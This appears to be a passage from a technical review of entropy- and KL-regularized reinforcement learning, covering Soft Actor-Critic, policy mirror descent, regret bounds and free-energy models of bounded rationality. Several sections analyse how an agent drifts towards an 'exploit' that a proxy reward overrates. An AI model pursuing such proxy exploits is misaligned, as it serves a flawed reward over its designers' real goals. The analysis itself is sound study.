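For example, suppose a robot with one motor has just received a reward of 1. The discount is 0.99 and the temperature is 0.2. In the next state, the actor outputs μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, and the noise draw is ε = 0.4. Then u = μ + σε = 0.7 and a' = tanh(0.7) = 0.604. The Gaussian log-density is −0.306 and the squashing correction adds 0.455, so log π = 0.149.

Suppose the slow-moving critics value this action at 10.0 and 9.4. The target is

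y = 1 + 0.99 × (9.4 − 0.2 × 0.149) = 10.28.

If the current critics gave the original state and action 10.5 and 9.9, the first moves down towards 10.28 and the second moves up.

Suppose the actor has the same output and noise draw in the state being updated, and the lower critic's value rises by 0.5 per unit of action. A small increase in u raises a by 0.635 times as much, so the critic contributes 0.5 × 0.635 = 0.317 to the gradient for μ. The entropy term contributes −λ × 2 tanh(u) = −0.242, because squashing compresses actions near the edge of the range and makes them less random. The total gradient for μ is therefore 0.076. For σ, the critic contributes 0.127 and the entropy term 0.303, for a total of 0.430. With a step size of 0.01, μ rises to 0.5008 and σ to 0.5043.

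The estimated entropy is −0.149, which is above the target of −1, so λ falls by 0.01 × (1 − 0.149), from 0.2 to 0.1915. In practice SAC averages all these slopes over 256 transitions and takes much smaller steps.

### Benchmarks and robots

In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC with other algorithms on six simulated walking and running tasks with 3 to 21 action dimensions, training each algorithm five times with different random seeds. SAC performed about as well as the other algorithms on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on the four-legged "Ant" or the two humanoids. Soft Q-learning learned every task, but more slowly than SAC and with lower final scores. A later version of SAC that sets the temperature automatically worked well on all the tasks without tuning for each one.

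Haarnoja and colleagues also trained two physical robots without simulation. Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, learned to walk on flat ground in 160,000 steps, or about two hours. It could then walk up and down a slope, push through wooden blocks and descend stairs, none of which it had encountered in training. The researchers credited entropy maximization for this but did not train a comparison policy without it. A three-fingered hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve to a set position from camera images in 20 hours. Learning took 3 hours when the hand received the valve's position directly, compared with 7.4 hours for PPO in earlier work.

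SAC trains with random actions, but its benchmark scores come from a deterministic policy that always takes the mean action, tanh(μ). On the Ant task, this generally gave a higher return than sampling. Many deployments also use the mean action, which discards the randomness that is optimal under the maximum entropy objective. Training with noisy actions still has some influence, because it favours behaviour that tolerates small errors. But the agent no longer spreads its choices over several good options, and if the critic overrates an action, the agent can take it every time.

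### Why it works

Researchers have given three main reasons for SAC's success: exploration, smoother optimization and stability.

Evidence suggests that the entropy term helps exploration by keeping the actor's outputs small enough for noise to change the action, a simpler mechanism than the search for diverse strategies. In *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) replaced SAC's entropy term with fixed added noise. On a humanoid with 17 action dimensions, performance fell sharply. The actor's outputs before squashing often went beyond ±10, where tanh is practically ±1, so the noise had no effect and the motors stayed at full power in one direction or the other. With the entropy term, which pushes μ downward as in the worked update, most outputs stayed within ±1.5. On a two-legged walker, the outputs stayed small even without the entropy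 term, and SAC did nearly as well without it.

Wang and colleagues then dropped entropy altogether and rescaled the outputs whenever their average size exceeded 1. This matched SAC on five difficult tasks, with ten runs each. When they also sampled recent experience more often, performance after a million steps was 21% above SAC on Ant and 24% above it on the humanoid. So on these benchmarks, the entropy term mainly keeps the actions away from their limits. Soft Q-learning's mazes are better evidence for the wider claim, though the DeepSea grid showed that random actions alone can take exponentially long to find a distant reward.

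*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) provides evidence that entropy makes optimization smoother. In one experiment, Ahmed and colleagues placed a small reward and a larger one in different corners of a 5-by-5 grid and computed the exact slope of the expected return, without sampling. Without an entropy bonus, about 25% of random starting policies ended at the smaller reward. With a bonus that decayed during training, none did. Because the slope was exact, better data cannot explain the improvement. They found that the two solutions lay on flat regions separated by a valley of poor policies, and that entropy opened a smoother path between them. In simulated robots, noisier policies also learned faster on some tasks but not others, though these experiments used a simpler learning algorithm than SAC.

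*Soft Actor-Critic* compared the stability of SAC and a deterministic variant over five runs of each on the hardest humanoid task. SAC's runs were similar, while the variant's differed widely. The two performed comparably on the other five tasks. The variant also lacked the separate value network that this early version of SAC had, so entropy was not the only difference between them.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, separated the two roles of entropy in SAC. The entropy term in the actor's loss keeps the current action random. The one in the critics' target also rewards the agent for reaching states where it can act randomly later, and only this term makes SAC solve the soft Bellman equation over many steps. Yu and colleagues removed the critics' term and kept the actor's. Across 26 simulated tasks, the reduced version generally did as well as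 full SAC or better. The two performed almost identically on four standard locomotion tasks, but the reduced version was much better at pushing objects and at picking and placing them. Full SAC can do worse partly because the entropy reward shrinks as λ falls, which keeps changing the critics' target. The reward can also distract the agent from its task, most clearly when the agent controls how long an episode lasts.

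This result weakens the case that SAC succeeds because of the theory behind it. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping each action random during training, which does not require the agent to value future randomness. Automatic tuning also weakens the case. Yu and colleagues note that λ typically starts at 1 and falls to a small value, so SAC usually ends training close to ordinary reward maximization.

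### SAC in 2025 and 2026

SAC is still widely used. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents automatic temperature tuning as the usual practice. For safety-critical control, it suggests a more conservative target entropy or a separate safety layer.

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) call SAC one of the most widely adopted algorithms in deep reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, they compared six alternatives on 14 tasks to see whether its critics could be improved, using about 27,000 training runs with randomly varied settings. Training the critic to estimate how much better each action is than the policy's average did not help. Results improved, especially in continuous control, when the critic's target used several real rewards from a stored stretch of experience before relying on the critic's estimate. In theory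 this target is biased, because an older policy chose the later actions in the stretch. Kleuker and colleagues did not correct for the bias and still saw a gain, even though they had centred the range of settings on values tuned for standard SAC.

More flexible actors could again keep several good options. A normalizing flow passes Gaussian noise through a series of invertible transformations, of which SAC's tanh is a very simple case. The density stays computable, so SAC's losses work unchanged, as Haarnoja and colleagues pointed out in 2018.

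Diffusion policies, which turn noise into an action over many small steps, are harder to use with SAC. All of SAC's losses contain log π(a|s), which is hard to compute for a diffusion policy because many paths from noise can lead to the same action. One solution is to penalise the KL divergence between distributions over whole paths. This is never smaller than the divergence between the distributions over final actions, so the penalised objective is a lower bound on the true one. The same kind of penalty appears in the fine-tuning of image models. Policies based on flow matching, which carry noise to an action along a smooth learned path, have a density that can be calculated by following the path, but doing so for every action in every update is slow. Both kinds of policy also need several network evaluations per action, whereas SAC's Gaussian policy needs one, which matters on a robot that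 must react many times a second.

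## Regularized policy optimization with fixed and moving base policies

Soft actor-critic adds an entropy bonus to the reward, while MPO limits how far each new policy moves from the last one. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, treat both as penalties on the policy. They replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with

V(s) = max over π of [ Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − Ω(π) ],

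where Ω is any strongly convex function of the action probabilities, a condition that guarantees a single best policy. If Ω is λ times the KL divergence from π0, V is the soft value. If Ω is the negative of Tsallis entropy, the best policy can rule out poor actions altogether. Repeated updates converge for every such Ω, just as they do for the soft Bellman equation. Neu, Jonsson and Gómez (2017), in *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes*, had earlier developed a similar framework for agents that maximize their average reward per step.

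A fixed penalty changes which policy is best. Geist and colleagues show that if the penalty Ω always lies between L and U, the policy that is best under the penalty has an expected return at most (U − L)/(1 − γ) below the highest possible. For an entropy bonus over n actions, this limit is λ log n/(1 − γ). With four actions, λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.4, compared with returns of up to 100 when rewards are at most 1. For a KL penalty, the logarithm of one over the smallest base probability replaces log n, so a base policy that nearly excludes the best action can lower the return much more.

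### Three choices of base policy

To avoid this loss, Geist and colleagues also consider a penalty on departures from the previous policy:

πₖ₊₁ = the policy π that maximizes Σ π(a|s) Qₖ(s,a) − λ KL(π||πₖ).

This is policy mirror descent. Mirror descent is an optimization method that follows the current slope but penalises divergence from the current point. When the divergence is squared distance, it reduces to gradient descent, with a projection back onto the allowed set if necessary. In policy mirror descent, λ acts as an inverse step size, so a larger λ means smaller steps.

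The designer therefore has three main choices of base policy, which lead to different places even if the values never change.

| Base policy | Policy after many updates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Gibbs policy with a uniform base | Soft Q-learning, soft actor-critic |
| Previous policy | All probability on the best actions | Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), MPO |
| Fixed reference | Gibbs policy with the reference as base | KL-regularized fine-tuning |

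Resetting the reference to the current policy during training turns a fixed base into a moving one.

A fixed reference can also stand in for an earlier reward, because applying the KL penalty is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus and an extra reward of λ log π0(a|s). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Residual Policy Gradient* that if π0 was optimal for an old reward with an entropy bonus at the same temperature, KL-regularized training finds the best policy for the sum of the old and new rewards.

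Trained networks only approximate this condition. Wang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the simulated robot Ant, which had already learned to walk, with an added reward for moving sideways. With the KL penalty, the sideways reward rose from 294 to 3,651 but the original reward fell from 4,581 to 369, so the total was lower than before fine-tuning. Weighting log π0 and the entropy bonus separately gave a higher total of 5,568, though the original reward still fell to 1,341.

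### How small steps add up

The mirror descent update is a single decision with a price on information, so its solution is the Gibbs policy with πₖ as the base. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

πₖ ∝ πₖ₋₁ exp(Qₖ₋₁/λ) ∝ πₖ₋₂ exp((Qₖ₋₂ + Qₖ₋₁)/λ) ∝ … ∝ π0 exp((Q₀ + … + Qₖ₋₁)/λ).

After k updates, the policy is the original base policy reweighted by exp(S/λ), where S is the sum of the k value estimates. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues, 2020) derives this result for a uniform starting policy. Since S is k times the average estimate, the policy is a Gibbs policy for the average estimate at temperature λ/k. If the values never change, k updates at temperature λ have the same effect as one update at λ/k.

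In the earlier three-action example, a single update at λ = 5 raised the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 0.7%. With a moving base, further updates at the same λ have the following effect:

| Updates | Effective temperature | Probability of the exploit | KL from previous policy (nats) | KL from original policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
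| 3 | 1.67 | 27% | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 73% | 0.45 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 1 | 95% | 0.17 | 6.36 |

No single update moves the policy by more than 0.45 nats, and the five divergences add up to only 0.95, yet the last policy is 6.36 nats from the original. Unlike distances, KL divergences between successive policies don't sum to an upper bound on the divergence between the first and last. At λ = 50 the agent would reach the same policy after 50 updates. Like MPO's KL limit, a small step size limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, prove the general version for finite decision processes. Without any other penalty, policy mirror descent converges to an optimal policy at every constant step size, even when several policies are optimal.

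With the original policy as a fixed base, the exploit would stay at 0.7% however many updates the agent made. A designer can also combine the two penalties, with weight λ on the divergence from π0 and weight μ on the divergence from πₖ. The update is then

πₖ₊₁ ∝ π0^(λ/(λ+μ)) πₖ^(μ/(λ+μ)) exp(Qₖ/(λ+μ)).

If the values stay the same, each update multiplies the gap in log-odds between the current policy and the Gibbs policy at temperature λ by μ/(λ + μ). The policy therefore converges to that Gibbs policy, and μ affects only how quickly. With both weights at 5, the exploit's probability rises towards 0.7% and never exceeds it.

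### Averaging out errors

The moving base has an advantage when the value estimates are noisy. Vieillard and colleagues compare it with ordinary approximate value iteration, in which the agent makes an error in each round of value estimates. Without a penalty, the standard bound on the final policy's shortfall is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times a weighted average of the sizes of the errors, plus a term that vanishes like γ^k. With a penalty on departures from the previous policy, the bound after k rounds is

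2/(1 − γ) × (size of the average error) + 4v/((1 − γ)k),

where v is the largest possible value, including an allowance for the penalty. Errors of +1 and −1 have an average size of 1, but their average is 0. If errors are independent from round to round and zero on average, the agent with the moving base converges to the optimal policy, while the unpenalised one need not converge at all. The multiplier in front of the errors also falls, from 19,800 to 200 at γ = 0.99. In exchange, the effect of the starting point fades like 1/k, which is eventually much slower than γ^k.

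Vieillard and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a small simulation, where a higher λ made learning slower but somewhat steadier. Their proof assumes the agent computes each policy update exactly, which is realistic for a short list of actions but not for a neural network. Averaging also can't remove an error that recurs in every round. If a proxy reward overrates an exploit, it does so each time, and the error accumulates as the estimates are summed.

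A uniform base alone doesn't average errors, because each new policy depends only on the latest estimate. Vieillard and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain why entropy bonuses help on their own. Combining an entropy bonus of weight λ with the moving penalty of weight μ produces a moving average of past errors. If the errors are independent, the averaging divides their variance by about 1 + 2μ/λ, which is 19 when μ is nine times λ.

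*On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent* (2025) tested the two penalties together on four small tasks, in more than 500,000 training runs. Some regularization was necessary to solve the tasks, but either penalty could partly substitute for the other. Performance was sensitive to the weights of both penalties, and keeping the weights constant often worked better than adjusting them during training. The tests measured how well agents learned the given reward, so they don't show that one penalty can substitute for the other in controlling how far a policy ends up from its starting point.

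### Policy gradients and soft Q-learning

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) showed in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that policy-gradient methods and soft Q-learning make the same update on average, although they are formulated differently. Policy-gradient methods follow the slope of expected return by making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, while soft Q-learning fits value estimates to targets.

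The Gibbs formula makes it possible to write Q in terms of a policy and a state value:

Q(s,a) = V(s) + λ log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)).

Soft Q-learning reduces ½(y − Q(s,a))², where the target y = r + γV(s') stays fixed during the update. With δ = y − Q(s,a) for the error and ∇ for the slope in the network's parameters, the update direction is

δ∇Q(s,a) = δ∇V(s) + λδ∇log π(a|s).

The first term fits the state value. The second, averaged over actions from π, is λ times the policy gradient for KL-penalized expected reward. The V(s) inside δ drops out of that average because the action probabilities sum to 1.

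The match requires actions drawn from the current policy, so it does not directly apply to old data from a replay buffer. Schulman and colleagues found that the match held in practically relevant settings on Atari games. Richemond and Maginnis proved a weaker equivalence, that both methods give the same result once fully trained.

Schulman and colleagues also relate damped Q-learning to the natural policy gradient. Damped Q-learning moves Q only a fraction η of the way to its new value, and the natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the policy rather than in its parameters. The logarithm of a Gibbs policy is linear in Q, apart from the normalizing constant, so damping is the same as the update with two penalties above, with η = λ/(λ + μ).

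The entropy term is easy to get wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that common implementations count only the entropy of the current step, while a formula in Schulman and colleagues' paper counts that step twice. The correct method subtracts λ log π(a|s) from the reward at every step. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, PPO scored 4,994 on average with the correct method, 3,292 with current-step entropy only, 2,255 with no entropy term, and −115 with the double count. On Ant, the correct method did no better than PPO with no entropy term. Each average covers only five training runs, and the current-step version used a different entropy coefficient.

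### Path consistency

The formula that links Q to the policy also gives a way to learn from whole stretches of experience. If each action leads to one certain next state, the optimal policy and soft values satisfy

V(s) = r(s,a) − λ log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)) + γV(s')

for every action, including those the agent rarely takes. In the three-action example at λ = 1, the exploit has a reward of 10 and a log ratio of 6.86, which leaves 3.14. The first action has a reward of 0 and a log ratio of −3.14, which also leaves 3.14. This common number is the soft value.

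Chaining the equation over d steps gives

V(s₀) = Σ γ^t [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − λ log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π0(aₜ|sₜ)) ] + γ^d V(s_d),

where t runs from 0 to d − 1. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy network and a value network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides, using an entropy bonus in place of a stated π0. Their method is path consistency learning. The equation must hold on any path, so the method can use old experience without correcting for which policy produced it. When next states are random, the equation holds only on average, and squaring the error of single samples introduces a bias. The 2018 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes soft Q-learning as the one-step case. It also covers a successor, Trust-PCL, which adds a relative-entropy penalty to keep learning stable while still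 reusing old data.

### How fast the methods converge

Most convergence proofs assume a finite problem and exact values. Under those conditions, mirror descent with only the moving penalty converges sublinearly at a constant step size, with an error that shrinks roughly like 1/k after k updates. With suitably adapted step sizes, it converges linearly, meaning each update shrinks the error by a constant factor, γ. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves both rates for a version that updates its value estimates gradually instead of recomputing them for each policy.

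A fixed penalty on the policy makes fast convergence easier. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extended policy mirror descent to general penalties. It converges linearly when the moving divergence matches the fixed penalty, as KL divergence matches entropy. The update with two penalties also converges linearly in a single decision, where the gap shrinks by μ/(λ + μ) with each update. Plain gradient ascent on an entropy-regularized objective converges linearly for softmax policies too, a 2020 result that *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds on. All these methods converge to the regularized optimum, not to the policy with the highest reward.

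For continuous states and actions, earlier convergence proofs needed exact advantages, which are action values minus the state value. They showed convergence at a sublinear rate, or at a linear rate under an extra "concentrability" condition on which states the policies visit. *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (2026) allows a critic to learn the advantages as the policy changes. Such guarantees still mostly do not cover the neural networks that practical agents use.

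### Regret, and its benchmark

Convergence rates count updates, while regret counts what an agent loses as it learns. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared their agents with one that collects the most reward, and Geist and colleagues bound a similar shortfall. Recent work on KL-regularized learning instead defines regret over T rounds as

Σ [ J(π*) − J(πₜ) ],

where J is expected reward minus the KL penalty and π* is the Gibbs policy.

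Regret of this kind can grow very slowly because, once the error in the agent's estimates is small compared with λ, the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Errors typically shrink like 1/√t, so the losses shrink like 1/t. Over a million rounds, losses of 1/t add up to about 14, whereas losses of 1/√t would add up to about 2,000. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a logarithmic bound, assuming that the agent's family of models contains the true Q and remains adequate after each Bellman update. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on this measure may not have the best possible regret in plain reward.

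*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows the agent's models to be wrong by a known amount, and this error adds to the regret. Its result for decisions over many steps also assumes that the agent's confidence estimates are valid.

Liu asks how many samples an agent needs if it can query a simulator at any state and action. With K state-action pairs, known rewards between 0 and 1, and H = 1/(1 − γ), the number needed to come within ε of the regularized optimum is, up to logarithmic factors,

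KH³ / (ε × max(ε, λ)),

and no algorithm can do better over a wide range of ε. At λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is a tenth of what the problem would require without a penalty. The saving depends on accepting the regularized optimum as the goal. To get within ε of the highest reward, the agent needs a λ well below ε, and the saving disappears. At the other extreme, the base policy is within H³/(8λ) of the regularized optimum, so with a large enough λ the agent needs no data at all.

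None of these measures includes true utility. In the three-action example at λ = 1, an agent that has learned the Gibbs policy has zero regret and an expected true utility of −94.9 per decision. An agent that keeps the base policy has an expected true utility of −0.001 per decision, but its regret grows by 3.03 with every decision. Hong and colleagues allow for wrong models, but this does not bring in true utility, because it covers errors in the agent's model of the reward it receives, not errors in the reward itself.

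## Free-energy models of bounded rational agents

Control theorists and machine-learning researchers penalise information because the penalty makes a problem easier to solve or learning more stable. Researchers in bounded rationality use the same penalty to represent the effort of thinking, and ask how an agent should choose when it cannot examine every option. Ortega and Braun give the example of an antelope that has seen a predator and would probably be eaten before it had compared every escape route. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of searching for a long straw. Anyone can find the longest of ten straws by measuring them all, but in a huge unsorted pile there is no obvious improvement on picking straws at random until one is long enough.

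Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, ignores the resources this search uses. Ortega and colleagues look for a rule that an agent can follow without calculating the resources its own thinking uses. They object to subtracting a penalty for those resources from the utility and maximizing the difference, because this creates a new maximization problem that is typically harder than the first and uses resources of its own. Penalizing those resources too creates a third problem, and so on without end.

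### Deliberation as a change of distribution

In their theory, the base policy π0 describes how the agent would choose with no time to think. Deliberation changes π0 into a new policy π. Ortega and Braun derive the price of this change from three assumptions about narrowing a set of possibilities to a smaller one:

1. The cost depends only on the probability p of the smaller set, given the larger one.
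2. Narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing all at once.
3. Reaching a less probable set costs more.

Two stages with probabilities p and q are equivalent to one stage with probability pq, so the cost function f must satisfy f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Under the third assumption, the only solutions are f(p) = −λ log p for some positive λ. Similarly, compressing a one-molecule gas to a fraction p of its volume at constant temperature takes work proportional to −log p.

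To get from sets to choices, Ortega and colleagues model deliberation as a search. Each option x is a region that contains a share π0(x) of all the points in a large space. The agent draws points at random until one lands in a target set, which covers a fraction a(x) of each region. A draw succeeds with probability p = Σ π0(x) a(x), and a successful draw selects x with probability π(x) = π0(x) a(x)/p. Taking logarithms and averaging over π gives

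−λ log p = −λ Σ π(x) log a(x) + λ KL(π||π0).

The left-hand side is the cost of the whole search. Ortega and colleagues define the utility U(x) as λ log a(x) plus a constant. The negative of the right-hand side is then the expected utility minus λ times the KL divergence, up to that constant. This is the free energy, and the Gibbs policy maximizes it.

### Why the cost is a KL divergence

This derivation defines utility through the search itself. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, instead treat utility and probability as separate and start from a weaker idea of cost. For a uniform base policy, they break deliberation into small steps that each move probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. For other base policies, they compare the ratios π(x)/π0(x) instead of the probabilities. Any function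 that increases with every such step can serve as a cost, including many divergences.

Additivity, the second assumption on the list, singles out the KL divergence. Gottwald and Braun show that a decision requires the same resources in one step as in several only if those resources are measured by a multiple of the KL divergence. Under the other divergences in the large family they study, deciding in one step requires at least as many resources as deciding in several.

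Suppose an agent must choose one of eight equally likely options. The KL divergence totals log 8 = 2.08 nats whether the agent chooses in one step or halves the list three times, at 0.69 nats per halving. The chi-squared divergence, Σ π(x)²/π0(x) − 1, is 7 for the single step but totals 3 for the three halvings, at 1 each.

The effort a real search takes depends on the method. Three comparisons are enough to find an entry in a sorted list of eight, while an unsorted list may require checking nearly every entry. The KL divergence is the same in both cases. Gottwald and Braun suggest that it may represent the minimum effort any method requires, but they leave open how generally this holds.

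The direction of the theory's predictions depends less on additivity. Gottwald and Braun prove that lowering λ moves the Gibbs policy further from π0 by every cost measure they allow, not just by the KL divergence. But the policy's exponential form does depend on using KL.

### Choosing by rejection sampling

Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent can follow the Gibbs policy without computing it. The method is rejection sampling:

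1. Draw an option x from π0.
2. Accept it with probability exp((U(x) − U*)/λ), where U* is a target at least as high as the best utility available.
3. If the option is rejected, draw again.

The chance of drawing and accepting x is π0(x) exp((U(x) − U*)/λ). This is proportional to its Gibbs probability, so accepted options follow the Gibbs policy exactly. Summing over all options gives the chance that any one draw succeeds, p = Z exp(−U*/λ). The average number of draws is 1/p:

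E[N] = exp(U*/λ)/Z = exp((U* − F)/λ),

where F = λ log Z is the soft value. The agent never computes Z and never compares two options, so it can check many options in parallel. If it doesn't know the best utility, it can set U* too high and still get the right distribution, but every excess of λ multiplies the number of draws by 2.7.

Ortega and colleagues tested the method on one million options with shuffled utilities x², where x was evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and a uniform π0. They ran the sampler 300 times at each temperature. The number of draws grew roughly in proportion to 1/λ, with diminishing returns in utility. For these utilities and U* = 1, the formulas give the following averages.

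| λ | Average draws | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (base policy) | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 0.99 |
| Full search | 1,000,000 | 1 |

An agent can need more draws than the average. At λ = 0.1, it must allow for 85 draws to be 99% sure of accepting one.

With ten million options and the same spread of utilities, the sampler would not need more draws, because the number of draws depends on how common good options are under π0. As in path integral control, it needs many draws to find good options that are rare under π0.

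The search effort and the KL divergence can also differ widely. For the Gibbs policy π, the formula for E[N] can be rearranged as

log E[N] = KL(π||π0) + (U* − E_π[U])/λ.

In the earlier example of a rare exploit, the divergence was only 0.49 nats at λ = 2, and exp(0.49) is 1.6, but the sampler would need about 122 draws per decision. Its target is the exploit's reward of 10, so it rejects the other two actions more than 98% of the time.

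Herbert Simon, who began the study of bounded rationality in the 1950s, proposed that people satisfice, meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough. Ortega and colleagues describe their sampler as a random form of satisficing. Simon's simpler rule can need fewer draws. In the million-option problem, an agent that takes the first option with a utility of at least 0.8 needs 9.5 draws on average and gets an average utility of 0.90, while the sampler needs 19 draws to get 0.89. The Gibbs policy gives the highest utility for a given KL divergence, but not for a given number of draws. With a fixed threshold, however, the search never ends if no option reaches it.

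### Certainty equivalents, risk and distrust

In this theory the soft value is a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed utility that the agent would consider as good as facing the decision. Ortega and Braun also allow λ to be negative, in which case the policy minimizes the free energy instead of maximizing it. Suppose an outcome is worth 0 or 10, with equal base probabilities.

| λ | Certainty equivalent |
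|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 10 (the maximum) |
| 1 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 7.2 |
| Very large, positive or negative | 5 (the average) |
| −5 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 0.7 |
| Just below 0 | 0 (the minimum) |

If the agent controls the outcome, a positive λ reflects its limited resources. If chance or another agent controls the outcome, a positive λ reflects optimism or trust, and a negative λ reflects caution or distrust, as if an opponent had some influence over the outcome.

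A decision tree can have a different temperature λ(s) at each point s. Working backwards from the end, its certainty equivalents are

F(s) = λ(s) log Σ π0(x|s) exp((r(x|s) + F(s,x))/λ(s)),

where x is the next move, whoever makes it, and F(s,x) is the certainty equivalent after that move. A small positive λ at the agent's moves and a very large λ at chance events gives ordinary expected utility maximization. A small positive λ for the agent and a small negative one for its opponent gives approximately the minimax rule for games, which assumes that the opponent will make the worst move for the agent. With a positive λ at both, the agent seeks risk, like the gambler in Levine's exact conditioning.

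Ortega and colleagues apply these trees to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In it, one box holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People who win a prize for drawing black usually choose the known box. If the winning colour changes to white, most still choose it. This pair of choices violates expected utility theory, and Leonard Savage, who formulated the theory, was among the people who made them. No single set of beliefs about the unknown box can justify both choices. If black has less than a 50% chance there, white must have more, so someone who avoids the unknown box when black wins should choose it when white wins.

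A negative temperature for the unknown mix can explain both choices. Let the prize be worth 1 and λ = −0.2, and let all 101 possible mixes be equally likely under the base distribution. The unknown box then has a certainty equivalent of 0.32 whichever colour wins, compared with 0.5 for the known box.

Choices alone cannot establish that distrust is the right explanation. Ortega and colleagues show that replacing λ with any other nonzero temperature λ' leaves both the policy and the certainty equivalent unchanged if the utilities become

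V(x) = F + (λ'/λ)(U(x) − F).

A cautious minimax problem can become one in which the agent picks a harmful action because it expects its environment to save it. An observer must know the utilities independently to infer the temperature from behaviour.

### When the agent also chooses its base policy

An agent that faces many situations can save effort by choosing a good π0. Suppose that situation w occurs with probability ρ(w), the agent's policy there is π(a|w), and a single base policy serves all situations. For given policies, the average KL divergence is lowest when π0 is the agent's own average behaviour:

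π0(a) = Σ ρ(w) π(a|w).

The average divergence then equals the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how much an observer could learn about the situation by seeing the action. Leibfried and Braun (2016) explain in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* that the agent can find the solution by alternately computing the Gibbs policies for the current π0 and resetting π0 to their average. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm from rate-distortion theory, the study of how far a message can be compressed when some errors are acceptable. The theory's error measure corresponds to the negative of utility.

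For example, suppose one situation occurs 80% of the time and another 20%, and each has its own correct action. A correct action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. At λ = 0.5 the results are as follows.

| | Uniform base policy | Best base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the common situation | 88% | 98% |
| Correct in the rare situation | 88% | 47% |
| Correct overall | 88% | 88% |
| Information cost (nats) | 0.33 | 0.14 |

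With the best base policy, the agent reaches the same overall accuracy using less than half the information, but it is now wrong more than half the time in the rare situation. Above λ = 0.72 it always takes the common action, whatever the situation. Gottwald and Braun found the same pattern in a simulated task with 20 situations. When the penalty on information was high, the agent considered only the actions that suited the most probable situations.

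Economists call this kind of behaviour rational inattention. Christopher Sims introduced it in 2003, modelling agents who can process only a limited amount of information about the economy, measured by mutual information. In Matějka and McKay's model, the base probabilities are likewise the decision-maker's average choice probabilities. Ortega and colleagues penalise searching through options rather than learning their payoffs, but the mathematics is the same.

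Leibfried and Braun used the mutual information cost to train neural networks. They penalised either each artificial neuron or the whole network for departing from its average behaviour. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the penalty prevented overfitting. The results were competitive with dropout, a common method that switches off neurons at random during training.

### People under time pressure

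Applied to human choice, the theory predicts that people rely more on their habits when they have less time. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested this by giving timed puzzles to 30 online participants. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles around a central pattern. Participants had to colour three central circles so that every patch matched at least one of them in both colour and position. Only one of the eight possible answers was correct. After 90 practice puzzles of 10 seconds each, participants attempted 285 more with limits of 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance how long they would have for each.

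Ortega and Stocker fitted a utility for each answer to each puzzle and a temperature for each duration. The average KL divergence between a participant's choices and the model's was 0.035 bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). A uniform base policy fit significantly worse, at 0.050 bits. When time was short, participants tended to give the answer that had been correct most often. The inverse temperature 1/λ rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time allowed.

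These results support a non-uniform base policy, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. Ortega and Stocker estimated the base policy from the same choices they used the model to explain, and fitting the utilities made the model considerably more flexible.

Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, used a task with known utilities, 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Ten people moved a robotic handle towards one of four overlapping targets, 15 cm away and 2.5 degrees apart. They had to start moving within a short or a longer time limit and finish within 300 milliseconds. In two of the three conditions, some targets were more likely than others. Each person completed six blocks of 500 trials.

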